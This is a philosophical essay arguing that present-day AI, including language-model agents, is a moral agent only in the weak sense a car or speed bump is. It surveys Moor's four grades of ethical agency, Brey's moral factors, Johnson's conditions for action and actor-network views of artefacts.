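# Whether Present-Day AI Is a Moral Agent Only in the Weak Sense in Which a Car Is

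## What it means to call AI a moral agent in the way a car is

In philosophy, a moral agent is a being that others can fairly hold to account for doing right or wrong. Philosophers traditionally reserved the term for humans. In the 1990s, some philosophers of technology began applying it to machines and even very simple devices, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has given this usage practical importance.

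On one view, present-day AI systems are moral agents only in the weak sense in which a car, a speed bump or a landmine is one. Such things can injure or protect people, but only people are responsible for what they do. Some critics think even this attributes too much agency to AI, since a car arguably does not act at all. Others think it attributes too little, since systems that plan their own steps and can discuss right and wrong seem to them different in kind from a car. Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "moral agent", "responsible" and "autonomous", each of which has at least two senses.

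### Moral agents and moral patients

There is no agreed definition of a moral agent, but Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, picks out three features that most definitions share. In this standard sense, a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to keep to moral standards, and is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

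Brey gives the example of a person who finds a wallet, weighs moral and non-moral considerations, judges that the right thing is to take the wallet to the police, forms an intention to do so, and does it. The expectation that people will do this is normative, since everybody knows that some people keep the wallets they find but still thinks they ought not to. Responsibility follows from the other two features. Blame is a fitting response to a finder who keeps the wallet, because the finder was able to do the right thing and ought to have done it. A machine with no capacity for moral judgement is therefore not a candidate for blame.

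This rests on a narrower idea of action than the everyday one. Brey defines an action as behaviour that comes from mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. John acts when he drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will help, but his blinking when sand gets into his eye is only behaviour. By these standards normal adults are moral agents, while young children, animals and inanimate objects are not. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* quotes two encyclopedias that define moral agents slightly differently. One defines them as beings expected to meet the demands of morality and the other as beings to whom responsibility can be ascribed, though both definitions cover much the same beings.

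A moral patient, by contrast, is a being that others can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2021) gives the example of simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices, which makes them patients but not agents. An ordinary car is neither. Someone who dents it may wrong its owner but not the car itself.

### Two kinds of responsibility, two kinds of autonomy

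Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, and morally responsible if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not deserve blame for it.

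The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most analyses share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, knew and could consider what might follow, and chose freely. A car whose brakes fail on a hill meets only the causal part of the first condition. People meet the rest to varying degrees, which is why responsibility for cars is already divided. According to Müller, the maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance, and the public authorities for the state of the roads.

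"Autonomy" similarly has two senses, a distinction Tollon takes from Deborah Johnson and Noorman, who write on the ethics of computing. In the engineering sense, which companies use when they advertise "autonomous" vehicles, a system is autonomous if it operates without substantive human control. In the moral sense, autonomy means governing one's own conduct by reasons one accepts, and philosophers have traditionally based human responsibility on it. The engineering sense sets a low bar. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, deny this kind of autonomy to a robot that can only follow one pre-set route, but grant it to a vehicle that drives many routes and responds to its surroundings with nobody at the controls. It also comes in degrees. Müller concludes that because responsibility requires the strong, moral kind of autonomy, a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without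 any question of its responsibility arising.

### Moor's four grades

The philosopher James Moor offered a finer scale in 2006 and restated it a year later. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) defines an ethical impact agent, in the "weakest sense", as one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, because they reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride in races. Camel owners had used children because they were small and light, according to a University of Oxford (2017) page, which quotes a report that every robot jockey meant one Sudanese boy freed and sent home. This large moral effect came entirely from replacing the boys rather than from any moral capacity in the robots.

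Moor also gives the cautionary example of a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so treated dates from 2000 on as earlier than those in the late 1900s. He classifies it as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards, even though its code hadn't changed, because this grade of agency depends only on effects.

Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. Cash machines must pay out the right amount, and they check the customer's balance and often cap the day's withdrawals. Moor describes these as designed reflexes. There are also vicious counterparts, such as a computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

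An explicit ethical agent handles ethical information itself. It can identify what is ethically relevant in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts *from* ethics, not merely according to it. In 2007 he thought such robots were still futuristic. Full ethical agents can do all this over a wide range of situations, can often justify their judgements, and also have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor doubted that a machine needs consciousness to be competent at ethics, but he still included it among the features of a full ethical agent.

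One machine can belong to several of Moor's grades, and he allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be only a matter of degree. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), judged the step from impact to implicit agent fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit much bigger, and the distance from explicit to full agency a "huge gulf".

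In Moor's scheme, only agents of the full grade can be morally responsible. Robots below that grade, he wrote, would have no rights, and people could hold them causally responsible and then repair them. So a machine could move from the lowest grade to the explicit one and still not be morally to blame for what it does.

### The weak sense, and a rival use of the phrase

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, noticed that people can use the popular term "artificial moral agent" without choosing between two meanings. In the strong sense, computers are moral agents comparable to human beings. In the weaker sense, a moral agent is a person or machine that performs a task for someone and whose behaviour has moral consequences. Johnson denies that computers are moral agents but insists that they belong within morality. Müller finds the same ambiguity and notes that several authors borrow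 "agent" from software engineering, where questions of rights and responsibilities do not come up.

Johnson's weaker sense of moral agency is slightly narrower than Moor's weakest one because it includes acting for somebody. A landmine acts for the army that laid it, while the millennium bug had consequences without acting for anyone. To cover both, this report defines weak moral agency as doing something, often on a person's behalf, that has moral consequences, without being morally responsible for it.

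Some writers use the same phrase for a more demanding notion. The reference entry *artificial moral agents* reserves "weak moral agency" for AI systems whose behavior meets ethical criteria because they decide by programmed ethical rules or algorithms, though they lack understanding and consciousness. A speed bump would not qualify, nor would a car with no ethical rules in its software. This notion is closer to Moor's implicit and explicit grades, and a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a denial that AI has one kind of weak agency for a denial that it has the other.

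### The claim, premise by premise

With these definitions the claim about AI becomes an argument:

1. A moral agent in the standard sense can reason about right and wrong, is subject to the expectation that it act rightly, and is morally responsible for what it does.
2. No present-day AI system is morally responsible for what it does, so none is a moral agent in the standard sense.
3. Anything that does things with moral consequences, and is not morally responsible for them, is a moral agent in the weak sense.
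4. Present-day AI systems do things with moral consequences, and so do cars, which are not morally responsible either.
5. Where anyone is morally responsible for what such a thing does, it is the people who made, supplied, maintained or used it.

Present-day AI systems are moral agents only in the weak sense in which cars are, and people remain responsible for what these systems do.

The third premise is a decision about how to use the word "agent", and Brey would rather not use it this way at all. Hardly anyone disputes the fourth. Johnson gives the example of a computer signal that turns off a life-support machine, and driving provides others every day. The fifth includes the qualification "where anyone is" because a machine's lack of responsibility does not prove that some person is responsible. As Müller points out, people do not assume that someone is responsible for every event.

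So the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which has wide support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents in any sense that would make them morally responsible. Recent work on language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, mostly supports the premise too. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments, and that a language model has only derived intentionality, meaning that its words are about something only because of how people made and use them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current models have moral competence if that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

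By contrast, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, for whom an artificial system could in principle be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and normative judgement. Someone in this camp can accept that today's AI is a moral agent only in the way a car is, yet reject that claim for later systems. The argument therefore applies to present-day AI and is not a proof about machines in general.

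### What more intelligence could change

A change in the size of a machine's effects is different from a change in its grade of agency or in who is responsible. People conflate these three changes when they object, as they often do, that the comparison must fail because AI is far more intelligent or autonomous than a car.

A more capable machine can have greater effects because it can do more things, in more places, to more people. But intelligence is not the only cause of greater effects, and not always the main one. *Is My Car Evil?* (Barbetta, 2019) recalls the trading algorithm that cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012, a loss far greater than the software's intelligence would suggest.

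If weak moral agency consists only in having moral consequences without responsibility, then having bigger consequences does not make something more of a weak moral agent. A lorry can do more damage than a bicycle, but both are weak moral agents to the same degree. The definition includes neither intelligence nor autonomy, so adding either to a machine does not change its status.

A machine moves up Moor's scale only if the way it handles ethical information changes, and engineering autonomy does not guarantee that. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* presents a scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that measures autonomy and ethical sensitivity separately. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a computer program for learning medical ethics, is the reverse. Philosophers disagree about whether greater intelligence would bring ethical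 sensitivity with it. Müller contrasts a Kantian tradition, in which higher rationality goes with a better grasp of morality, with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that intelligence and morality vary independently. Even if the Kantian view is right, greater intelligence would raise a machine's grade only by improving its grasp of morality.

Responsibility can shift among people, or it can pass from people to a machine. If software takes over the steering, the person in the driving seat controls less, and since control is one of the ordinary conditions of responsibility, the maker may have to answer for more. This can happen without the car gaining any moral capacity. For responsibility to pass to the car itself, the car would have to meet the conditions of knowledge and free choice, or some other test that a philosopher proposes and defends in their place.

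So anyone who argues that greater intelligence gives AI a higher moral status needs a further criterion. The usual candidates are learning, understanding, consciousness and responsiveness to moral reasons, which is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and change one's conduct because of them. By definition, no amount of intelligence could by itself stop AI from being a weak moral agent, so defenders of the weak-agency claim have to argue that AI is a moral agent only in that sense.

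### Four comparison cases

Four machines make useful test cases: an ordinary car, a car with driver assistance, a driverless taxi, and a language-model agent. The last is an AI system that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for example by searching the web, writing files and sending messages for a user.

| Case | Control from moment to moment | Grade it fairly clearly reaches | Grade in dispute |
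|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | The driver | Ethical impact, or implicit if it has safety alarms | None |
| Car with driver assistance | Software, with the driver monitoring | Implicit | None |
| Driverless taxi | Software | Implicit | Explicit |
| Language-model agent | Software, on a task that a user has set | Implicit | Explicit |

"The way a car is" covers two grades of moral agency, depending on the car. Formosa and Ryan place a plain kettle at the lowest grade, because it can burn someone's hand, and a kettle with a safety circuit-breaker one grade up, as an implicit ethical agent. By the same reasoning, a car that flashes a warning at an unbelted driver, an example Brey uses, is also an implicit ethical agent.

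Driver assistance makes a car much more autonomous in the engineering sense, but it doesn't raise the car's grade of moral agency. The driver becomes what Barbetta calls a monitor, who has to take over when the software goes wrong, and the car sounds an alert if the driver's hands leave the wheel for too long. One manufacturer made these alerts much more frequent a few months after a 2018 crash. The change reflected a moral judgement about acceptable risk, but people at the company made that judgement and wrote it into the software.

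Opinion is divided on how to class driverless taxis. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes autonomous vehicles, along with most current AI applications, as implicit agents because their moral behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints rather than reasoning about values. Formosa and Ryan describe a vehicle that would count as explicit. Facing an unavoidable crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer, because it is programmed to treat maximising total happiness as right. They think engineers could already build a crude version. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* calls even a simple laboratory robot explicit, because it simulates the consequences of each possible next move and chooses by safety and ethical rules, though it cannot justify its choice afterwards.

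Implicit is the safer grade for a taxi that predicts where pedestrians will step. The taxi might qualify for a higher grade if simulation plus a safety rule were enough, but that seems too low a standard. An aircraft's warning system also helps a pilot predict and avoid collisions, and Moor puts that system at the implicit grade. The pedestrian-counting car is a better candidate because it represents one outcome as morally preferable to another, but it is a thought experiment, and Müller doubts that real vehicles will ever face such dilemmas.

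The case for calling the language-model agent "explicit" is much stronger. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) credits the underlying models with a remarkable degree of "cognitive moral skill", the ability to pick out what is morally salient in a situation described fairly neutrally. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman (2025) put five classic moral dilemmas to models from eight developers and also asked the models directly about their ethical principles. Their judgements largely converged, and they typically stressed fairness, the particulars of the context and minimising harm. This is close to the test Moor recommended, which was to ask a robot for its justifications and assess them. Neuman cautions that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways, so a fluent justification is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

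How much that caution matters depends on which of Moor's wordings one uses. In 2007 he required an explicit agent to have general ethical principles "or at least act as if it had" them. His corresponding summary in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) leaves out the as-if clause. Under the earlier wording, a language-model agent that applies principles sensibly across varied situations is an explicit ethical agent, whatever goes on inside it. Under the later wording, someone has to show that it really has the principles. Keshet, who holds that reasons do not guide a model's outputs at all, would deny that it does.

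If the more generous classification is right, the language-model agent would rank at least one grade above any ordinary car. It would still be a weak moral agent in the sense adopted here, because explicit agency does not imply moral responsibility. The comparison with a car would be accurate about responsibility but misleading about nearly everything the agent can do.

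## Whether cars and speed bumps are agents at all

The comparison between AI and a car assumes that a car is an agent of some kind. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and sociologists of technology have debated whether artefacts (things people make for a purpose) are agents, mostly using simple examples such as guns, doors, seat belts and speed bumps. Whether artefacts are agents is a separate question from whether they are morally neutral, and several of these writers argue that they are neither.

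### The view that tools are neutral

The best-known statement of neutrality is the American gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Barbetta applies it to driving: cars don't kill people, because a car is only an instrument whose user decides what to do with it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends neutrality in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) as the "value neutrality thesis", which holds that artefacts neither have nor contain values.

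Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He concludes that objects have no values because they have no motives. Pitt admits that this nearly settles the question by definition, so he adds two arguments.

One of Pitt's arguments concerns where an object's values would be. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Robert Moses, the official behind the Long Island parkways near New York, had the overpasses built too low for buses in order to keep poorer city residents away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt asks where Moses's prejudice would be even if it were true. The blueprint lists the clearance under the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a value. The finished structure is just stone and pavement. Pitt also argues that every human decision involves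 values, and that many people make decisions about a product between the first idea and the sale. If objects did contain values, each would contain so many that naming one would be uninformative.

Pitt's main concern is responsibility. He describes a driver who brakes for a child but hits the child because the brakes fail. Either the driver neglected the brakes, or whoever made, fitted or inspected them did the job badly. In both cases a person is at fault, and Pitt suspects that people who deny that technology is neutral often want to say that the machine made them do it.

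He is right that blaming the brakes would be absurd, but he leaves out that a well-made and properly inspected part can still fail, and then nobody may be at fault. His argument about the blueprint is weaker. A banknote's worth is a fact about the banknote, even though nobody can find it by examining the paper and ink. It depends on how people made the note and what they do with it. The same could be true of an overpass's values.

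### Seat belts and doors

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, describes trying to break the law by driving without a seat belt. A red light flashed and a shrill alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he gave in. He could have had a mechanic disconnect the sensor, but engineers then designed a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour asks whether the morality was in him or in the car, and answers that he, the car, its engineers and the police together made him behave well.

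The rule here is that if the car is moving, the driver has a seat belt on. Latour calls such a rule a "program of action". People can follow it themselves or delegate it to someone else or to an object. To find out what an object does, Latour suggests imagining the work people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it. Without an automatic door-closer, the owners would need a porter, or would have to rely on everyone to shut the door behind them.

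Latour also uses the term "prescription" for what a device requires of its users. A door with a strong spring hits anyone who follows too closely behind another visitor. A hydraulic closer shuts gently, but it takes its energy from the person pushing, so Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not open the door unaided.

A worker with a red flag can make drivers slow down, and a mechanical dummy with a flag (Latour once mistook one for a man), a road sign or a speed bump (in French, a "laid policeman") can do the same job. Latour thinks that sociologists who look only at people will never find enough morality to explain why society holds together. He calls artefacts the "missing masses" and writes that "no human is as relentlessly moral as a machine".

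A speed bump and a police officer can both slow traffic, but they do it in different ways. An officer can wave an ambulance through, whereas the bump slows the ambulance too. Latour would not accept this as an objection, because he denies any natural difference between "action" and "behaviour". Barbetta explains that in actor-network theory, the school of thought Latour helped to found, an actor is literally anything that acts, and actions belong to networks of people and things.

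The sociologist John Law, who also belongs to this school, warned that treating people and objects alike is a method of analysis, not an ethical position. Barbetta sees a further difficulty: if a whole network causes a crash, including the driver, the sensors, the software and the parked truck that the car hits, responsibility is divided so widely that nobody seems to have any. The political theorist Jane Bennett accepted much of this in her study of the 2003 blackout that left 45 million people in North America without power. She thought people could still look for the sources of the harm, even if it became harder to assign blame.

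### Speed bumps and potholes

Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson proposed a narrower account in an unpublished paper of 2004, which Brey summarises. In their view, an agent must have effects and must have intentionality, but it need not have a mind. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Artefacts have effects in the world.
2. They are also directed at things outside themselves. A telephone, for example, is directed at fingers, ears and speech. This directedness comes from its function, which its designers intended.
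3. The function allows an explanation by reasons as well as by causes. A car slows at a speed bump because slowing cars is what the bump is for. A pothole may slow the car just as much, but it isn't for anything.
4. The speed bump is therefore an agent and the pothole is not. The bump is also a moral agent, because it enforces a moral rule and affects beings that can be wronged.
5. Responsibility for what it does lies with the people who gave it its function, above all the designers.

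Pitt's suspicion about motives does not apply to Powers and Johnson's account, because they use the word "agent" to lead back to the people responsible. Their account also clearly counts an ordinary car as a moral agent, because the car has a function and serious effects on people.

But a pothole can acquire something like a function without changing physically. Suppose a council learns of a pothole outside a school, notices that traffic has slowed down, and leaves it unrepaired for that reason. If having a function makes a thing an agent, the council's decision made the pothole an agent. Powers and Johnson could accept this, since a government can likewise turn paper into money by decree. The example still suggests that people's intentions are what separate a speed bump from a pothole.

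### How technology shapes its users' choices

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek reports that about once a month somebody asks him whether he really thinks we should blame cars for accidents. He doesn't. He believes that technologies play a part in moral agency, but not that they are moral agents in themselves. In his chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek collection, he complains that critics keep confusing the two claims.

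Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan measures features of the foetus that indicate its health, such as the fold at the back of the neck. It therefore presents the foetus as a possible patient and its parents as people with a decision to make. It doesn't force anyone to have an abortion, but even refusing the scan is now a choice. Verbeek calls this influence "mediation". He adds that nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion, so the designers' intentions cannot fully explain its moral effects.

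Cars mediate too, by changing both what a driver can notice and what people expect of everyone else. *An absurdist ethics of AI* compares a pedestrian who knocks somebody over with a driver who hits a person running across a highway. People would probably blame the pedestrian for not paying attention. They may blame the driver much less, because a fast car leaves little chance to see the person, and because highways are for cars, so the victim should have kept away.

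The philosopher Martin Peterson objected that mountains also influence climbers' decisions, yet nobody credits a mountain with intentions. He thinks artefacts matter morally only because human intentions are part of their history. Verbeek answers that he never said technologies have intentions of their own, only that they help to shape human ones. This deals with the charge of absurdity, but mountains also help to shape climbers' intentions. Verbeek's practical advice contains a better answer. Unlike a mountain, a scanner or a car is something people can redesign once they understand how it affects its users, and he wants designers to take responsibility for doing so.

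Two other critics, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, argued that if a man and his pistol act together as one moral agent, we should imprison both. Verbeek replies that a pistol can shape what a man does without being something we can blame.

Unlike Latour, who refuses to distinguish humans from nonhumans at the outset and describes both in the same terms, Verbeek keeps the distinction and rejects only the idea that the two exist in separate realms. In his view, humans do not have moral agency by themselves either, but only in their relations with things. The weak-agency claim about AI does not require a view this radical.

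### Values without agency

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes answer Pitt without calling anything an agent. Their chapter in the same collection asks whether designers can build into an object a value that matters for its own sake. They think a kitchen knife has no such value. It may serve someone's health by cutting bread, but health is not part of its function. A sea dike is different because its function is to protect the people behind it from flooding, and engineers and lawmakers set standards for dikes with that safety in mind. Likewise, the function of a speed bump is road safety.

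Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish the value an object embodies from the value people realise by using it in a particular place, because a speed bump on a racing track might only make the race more exciting. Their examples also weaken Pitt's point that there are too many values. Thousands of decisions may go into a dike, but it is easy to say which value the standards are about.

This account depends on what the designers intended. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that such accounts make an object's values hard to discover and unable to change. For example, whether Moses's overpasses embody racism would depend on his motives, which are disputed. Klenk instead looks at which actions an artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. An overpass too low for buses makes a bus trip to the beach less likely, whatever Moses wanted.

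On either account, some artefacts are not neutral, but that does not make them agents. A dike, for example, can embody safety just by being the right height.

### Brey's case against the word "agent"

Brey judges a concept's usefulness by whether it draws attention to something important without hiding something else that matters. He thinks that calling artefacts moral agents does draw attention to something important. Moral theory had mostly treated technology as a neutral means, and the new usage highlights how much technology affects people's conduct and what happens to them. An artefact can also make an outcome better or worse without influencing anyone's behaviour. For example, a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random is less fair than one that treats all users equally.

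Brey objects that calling artefacts agents hides what is special about human action. People act for reasons, and from those reasons we can learn their motives and how they might justify themselves. We can't learn this from the cause of a mere event. Brey thinks Powers and Johnson blur this difference when they credit artefacts with intentional states. A speed bump does not intend cars to slow down. Slowing them is its function, and traffic planners intended it to do that, but neither fact requires the bump to intend anything. It has only derived intentionality, a term Brey takes from the philosopher John Searle. He also worries about how we see ourselves. Part of what makes people valuable is that they can form beliefs and desires and choose to act on them, and the word "agent" no longer identifies this ability if screwdrivers are agents too.

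Calling a speed bump an agent also obscures the fact that people deliberate and speed bumps don't. We can change what a speed bump does only by reshaping or removing it. With people we can argue, persuade or threaten, and we usually turn to physical force last.

Finally, calling a speed bump an agent hides who is responsible. Philosophers mainly justify praise and blame on the grounds that people deserve them or that they encourage better behaviour. Neither reason applies to a speed bump, which can't deserve praise or blame and won't change in response to them.

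An obvious reply is to keep calling artefacts agents but add a qualifier, as in "weak moral agent". Brey rejects a similar proposal because he expects people to think less about deliberation and responsibility once these are no longer part of the basic concept. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction, which is most plausible where people drop the qualifier and simply say "agent".

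### The car as a moral factor

Brey proposes an alternative he calls structural ethics. It studies whole arrangements of people and things and how to improve them, whereas ordinary ethics studies individuals and how to persuade them to behave better. For example, to judge whether a surveillance system protects privacy, one has to look at the operators, their rules, and who can enter the room with the screens, as well as the cameras and software.

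Anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or somebody's moral behaviour is a "moral factor". Brey divides moral factors in three ways:

- **Positive or negative.** A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a given moral principle and negative if it works against it.
- **Intentional or accidental.** A factor is intentional if someone meant it to contribute in that way. Oil that a person pours on a road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor, while oil from a leak is an accidental one.
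- **Outcome-oriented or behaviour-oriented.** Some factors affect what happens, and others affect how people act.

An ordinary car belongs in several of these categories at once. Under the principle of keeping people safe, its seat-belt light is a positive, intentional and behaviour-oriented factor. Its airbag is also positive and intentional, but it is outcome-oriented because it protects the driver however the driver behaves. The exhaust is an accidental negative factor for other people's health, since nobody wanted the car to pollute. If high speed makes a driver fail to notice a pedestrian, the car is an accidental negative factor in the driver's behaviour. If the driver runs somebody over on purpose, the car becomes an intentional negative factor, because Brey counts the intentions of users as well as designers.

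Moor grades the machine as a whole, whereas Brey categorises its effects one at a time. Brey's approach is more useful after an accident, because a badly placed warning light and a driver's misuse of the car need different remedies and are the responsibility of different people. Artefacts themselves never bear responsibility in Brey's scheme.

According to Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, the main argument for describing AI systems as agents is that nobody could otherwise understand the systems' effects in complex interactions with people. They argue against this argument, and Brey's scheme is a good reason to agree with them, because it covers the effects of a car in some detail without treating the car as an agent.

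### Wandmacher's bright line

Brey would rather we didn't call artefacts agents, mainly because of what we would lose by doing so. Wandmacher (2016) claims more bluntly in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that artefacts are not agents.

Moor considered two ways of drawing a "bright line" between full ethical agents and everything below them. The first is to argue that only full ethical agents are agents at all, and the second is to argue that no machine could ever have the features that full agency requires. Moor rejected both. Wandmacher disputes only the first rejection, arguing that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents. A machine could therefore be moral, but only by becoming a full moral agent. Modelling moral behaviour, or being usable in morally charged ways, would not be enough.

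A car is something people can use in morally charged ways, so it does not meet Wandmacher's standard for agency. If Wandmacher is right, "weak moral agent" is a contradiction, and present-day AI is either a full moral agent or not an agent at all. The argument for weak agency would then lose its third premise, that anything with moral effects and no responsibility is a weak moral agent. The premises that AI is not responsible and that people are could still stand.

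Such a sharp line between agents and non-agents fits children poorly, because they become moral agents gradually. It would be odd to say that a ten-year-old who understands a good deal about fairness is no more an agent than a kettle. This is a reason to recognise partial agency in beings that already have some of the relevant capacities, but not in speed bumps, which have none.

### Storms and rivers

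If having moral effects were enough to make something a moral agent, a storm that floods a village would be one. Müller makes a related complaint that weaker versions of machine ethics risk counting a machine as having an ethics when it does not reflect or even act, while stronger versions may describe machines that do not yet exist.

Weak moral agency is open to this charge as well, since in ordinary English storms do a great deal that has moral consequences. The outcome depends on what else the definition requires:

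| What makes something an agent | Storm | Pothole | Speed bump | Ordinary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has moral effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has moral effects and a function that people gave it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state and can change its own rules | Doubtful | No | No | Mostly no |
| It acts on its own beliefs, desires and intentions | No | No | No | No |

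The third row roughly follows a definition by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, as *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises it. They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and count it as a moral agent if it can also cause good or evil. This definition probably excludes storms, but it also excludes speed bumps and most ordinary cars. Anyone who accepts it cannot say that AI is a moral agent in the way a car is, because most cars would not be moral agents.

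Only the second row counts the car as an agent but not the storm. It is close to Powers and Johnson's view, and Johnson also relied on the distinction between artefacts and natural things in her later work. She held that computer systems have intentionality but not mental states.

An artefact's function does not have to explain all of its effects. Nobody wanted the millennium bug or exhaust fumes, but both came from things people made for a purpose. Weak moral agency can be limited to artefacts and still cover all their moral effects, intended or not.

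This restriction is not arbitrary, because there is a reason for it besides excluding storms. People designed, sold and drove the car and could have done otherwise, whereas there are usually no such people behind a storm. So it makes sense to ask who is responsible for what the car did, even if the answer turns out to be nobody.

The charge of triviality is a serious problem for anyone who presents "AI is a moral agent" as a discovery, since the same would be true of a speed bump. It matters less for someone who says that AI is *only* a weak moral agent, because they mean that its status is nothing special, and a very undemanding category suits that claim.

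### A dispute about facts or about a word

Brey disagrees with Powers and Johnson mostly about how best to use the word "agent". All three think that a speed bump slows cars and has no mind, that people put it there, and that any responsibility belongs to people. They agree about nearly everything observable, so further study of speed bumps would not settle the dispute. Powers and Johnson gave "practical reasons" for calling artefacts agents, and Brey's reply is also practical.

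The disagreement with Latour and Verbeek is deeper because it is about human agency. If human agency is a product of networks, or exists only in relation to things, then Brey is wrong to contrast it with the passive role of artefacts. The examples of seat belts, speed bumps and scans show that objects strongly influence what people decide. This doesn't establish either claim about human agency, because it is compatible with the ordinary view that people are the ones deciding.

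*Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes "mechanistic" agency, the ability to act on information, from "volitional" agency, which involves decisions based on one's own desires. It argues that the choice between these definitions affects what we can hold an agent responsible for. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* therefore uses separate terms. A system has "artificial agency" if its behaviour merely looks goal-directed, and "delegated agency" if people have authorised it to act for a particular purpose. Neither is moral agency, and responsibility stays with the people who design the system and delegate to it.

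*Moral zombies* quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's warning that some terms are "linguistic Trojan horses", which bring in human concepts that have nothing to do with how a computer works. This danger is much greater with AI than with a car. Someone who hears a speed bump called an agent will not conclude that it can think. But a chatbot can write several paragraphs explaining its actions, and someone who hears it called an agent may easily take those paragraphs for its reasons. "Moral factor" is the safer term for both, though hardly anyone outside philosophy uses it.

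## The argument that a more autonomous AI is still a tool

In 2004, Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers were willing to call a speed bump an agent of a kind. But in 2006, writing alone, Johnson argued that computer systems are not moral agents by themselves and never can be. In her view, even a machine that runs for years without supervision, or learns things its makers never knew, acts only as part of something that people are doing. Later writers have made similar arguments about language models.

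Johnson insists that computers belong within morality. She calls them "moral entities" because how people design them makes a moral difference. The common summary of this position, "AI is just a tool", leaves that out.

### Five conditions for action

Johnson starts from a standard account in the philosophy of action. Behaviour counts as an action, and so as something we can judge morally, only if it meets five conditions:

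1. There is an agent with internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires. One of these states must be an "intending to act", and together they make up the agent's reason for acting.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour and direct it at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

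Computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily. A computer changes the pixels on a screen, makes a sound or alters the state of another machine. Changes inside the computer cause this behaviour and direct it at a result. The result can affect the outside world and hurt somebody, for example when the computer shows an offensive image or plants a virus.

Computers fail the first condition. Most of the debate had been about whether a computer's internal states could be mental. Johnson thinks people can call them that only by stretching the word, but she puts more weight on the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Each thinks she is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and sees a gun at hand. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom.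 She admits that such freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but holds that morality makes no sense without it. Since computers have no intendings that arise from freedom, what they do is not action.

One reply is that some computers are unpredictable too. Neural networks, for example, learn to behave in ways their programmers don't understand. Johnson answers that this may make them "free" in some sense, but that we can't know whether their unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters morally.

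That answer is a good reason not to call an unpredictable machine a moral agent, but it doesn't prove her conclusion that no machine could be one. If we cannot know whether a machine's freedom is like ours, we also cannot know that it never will be.

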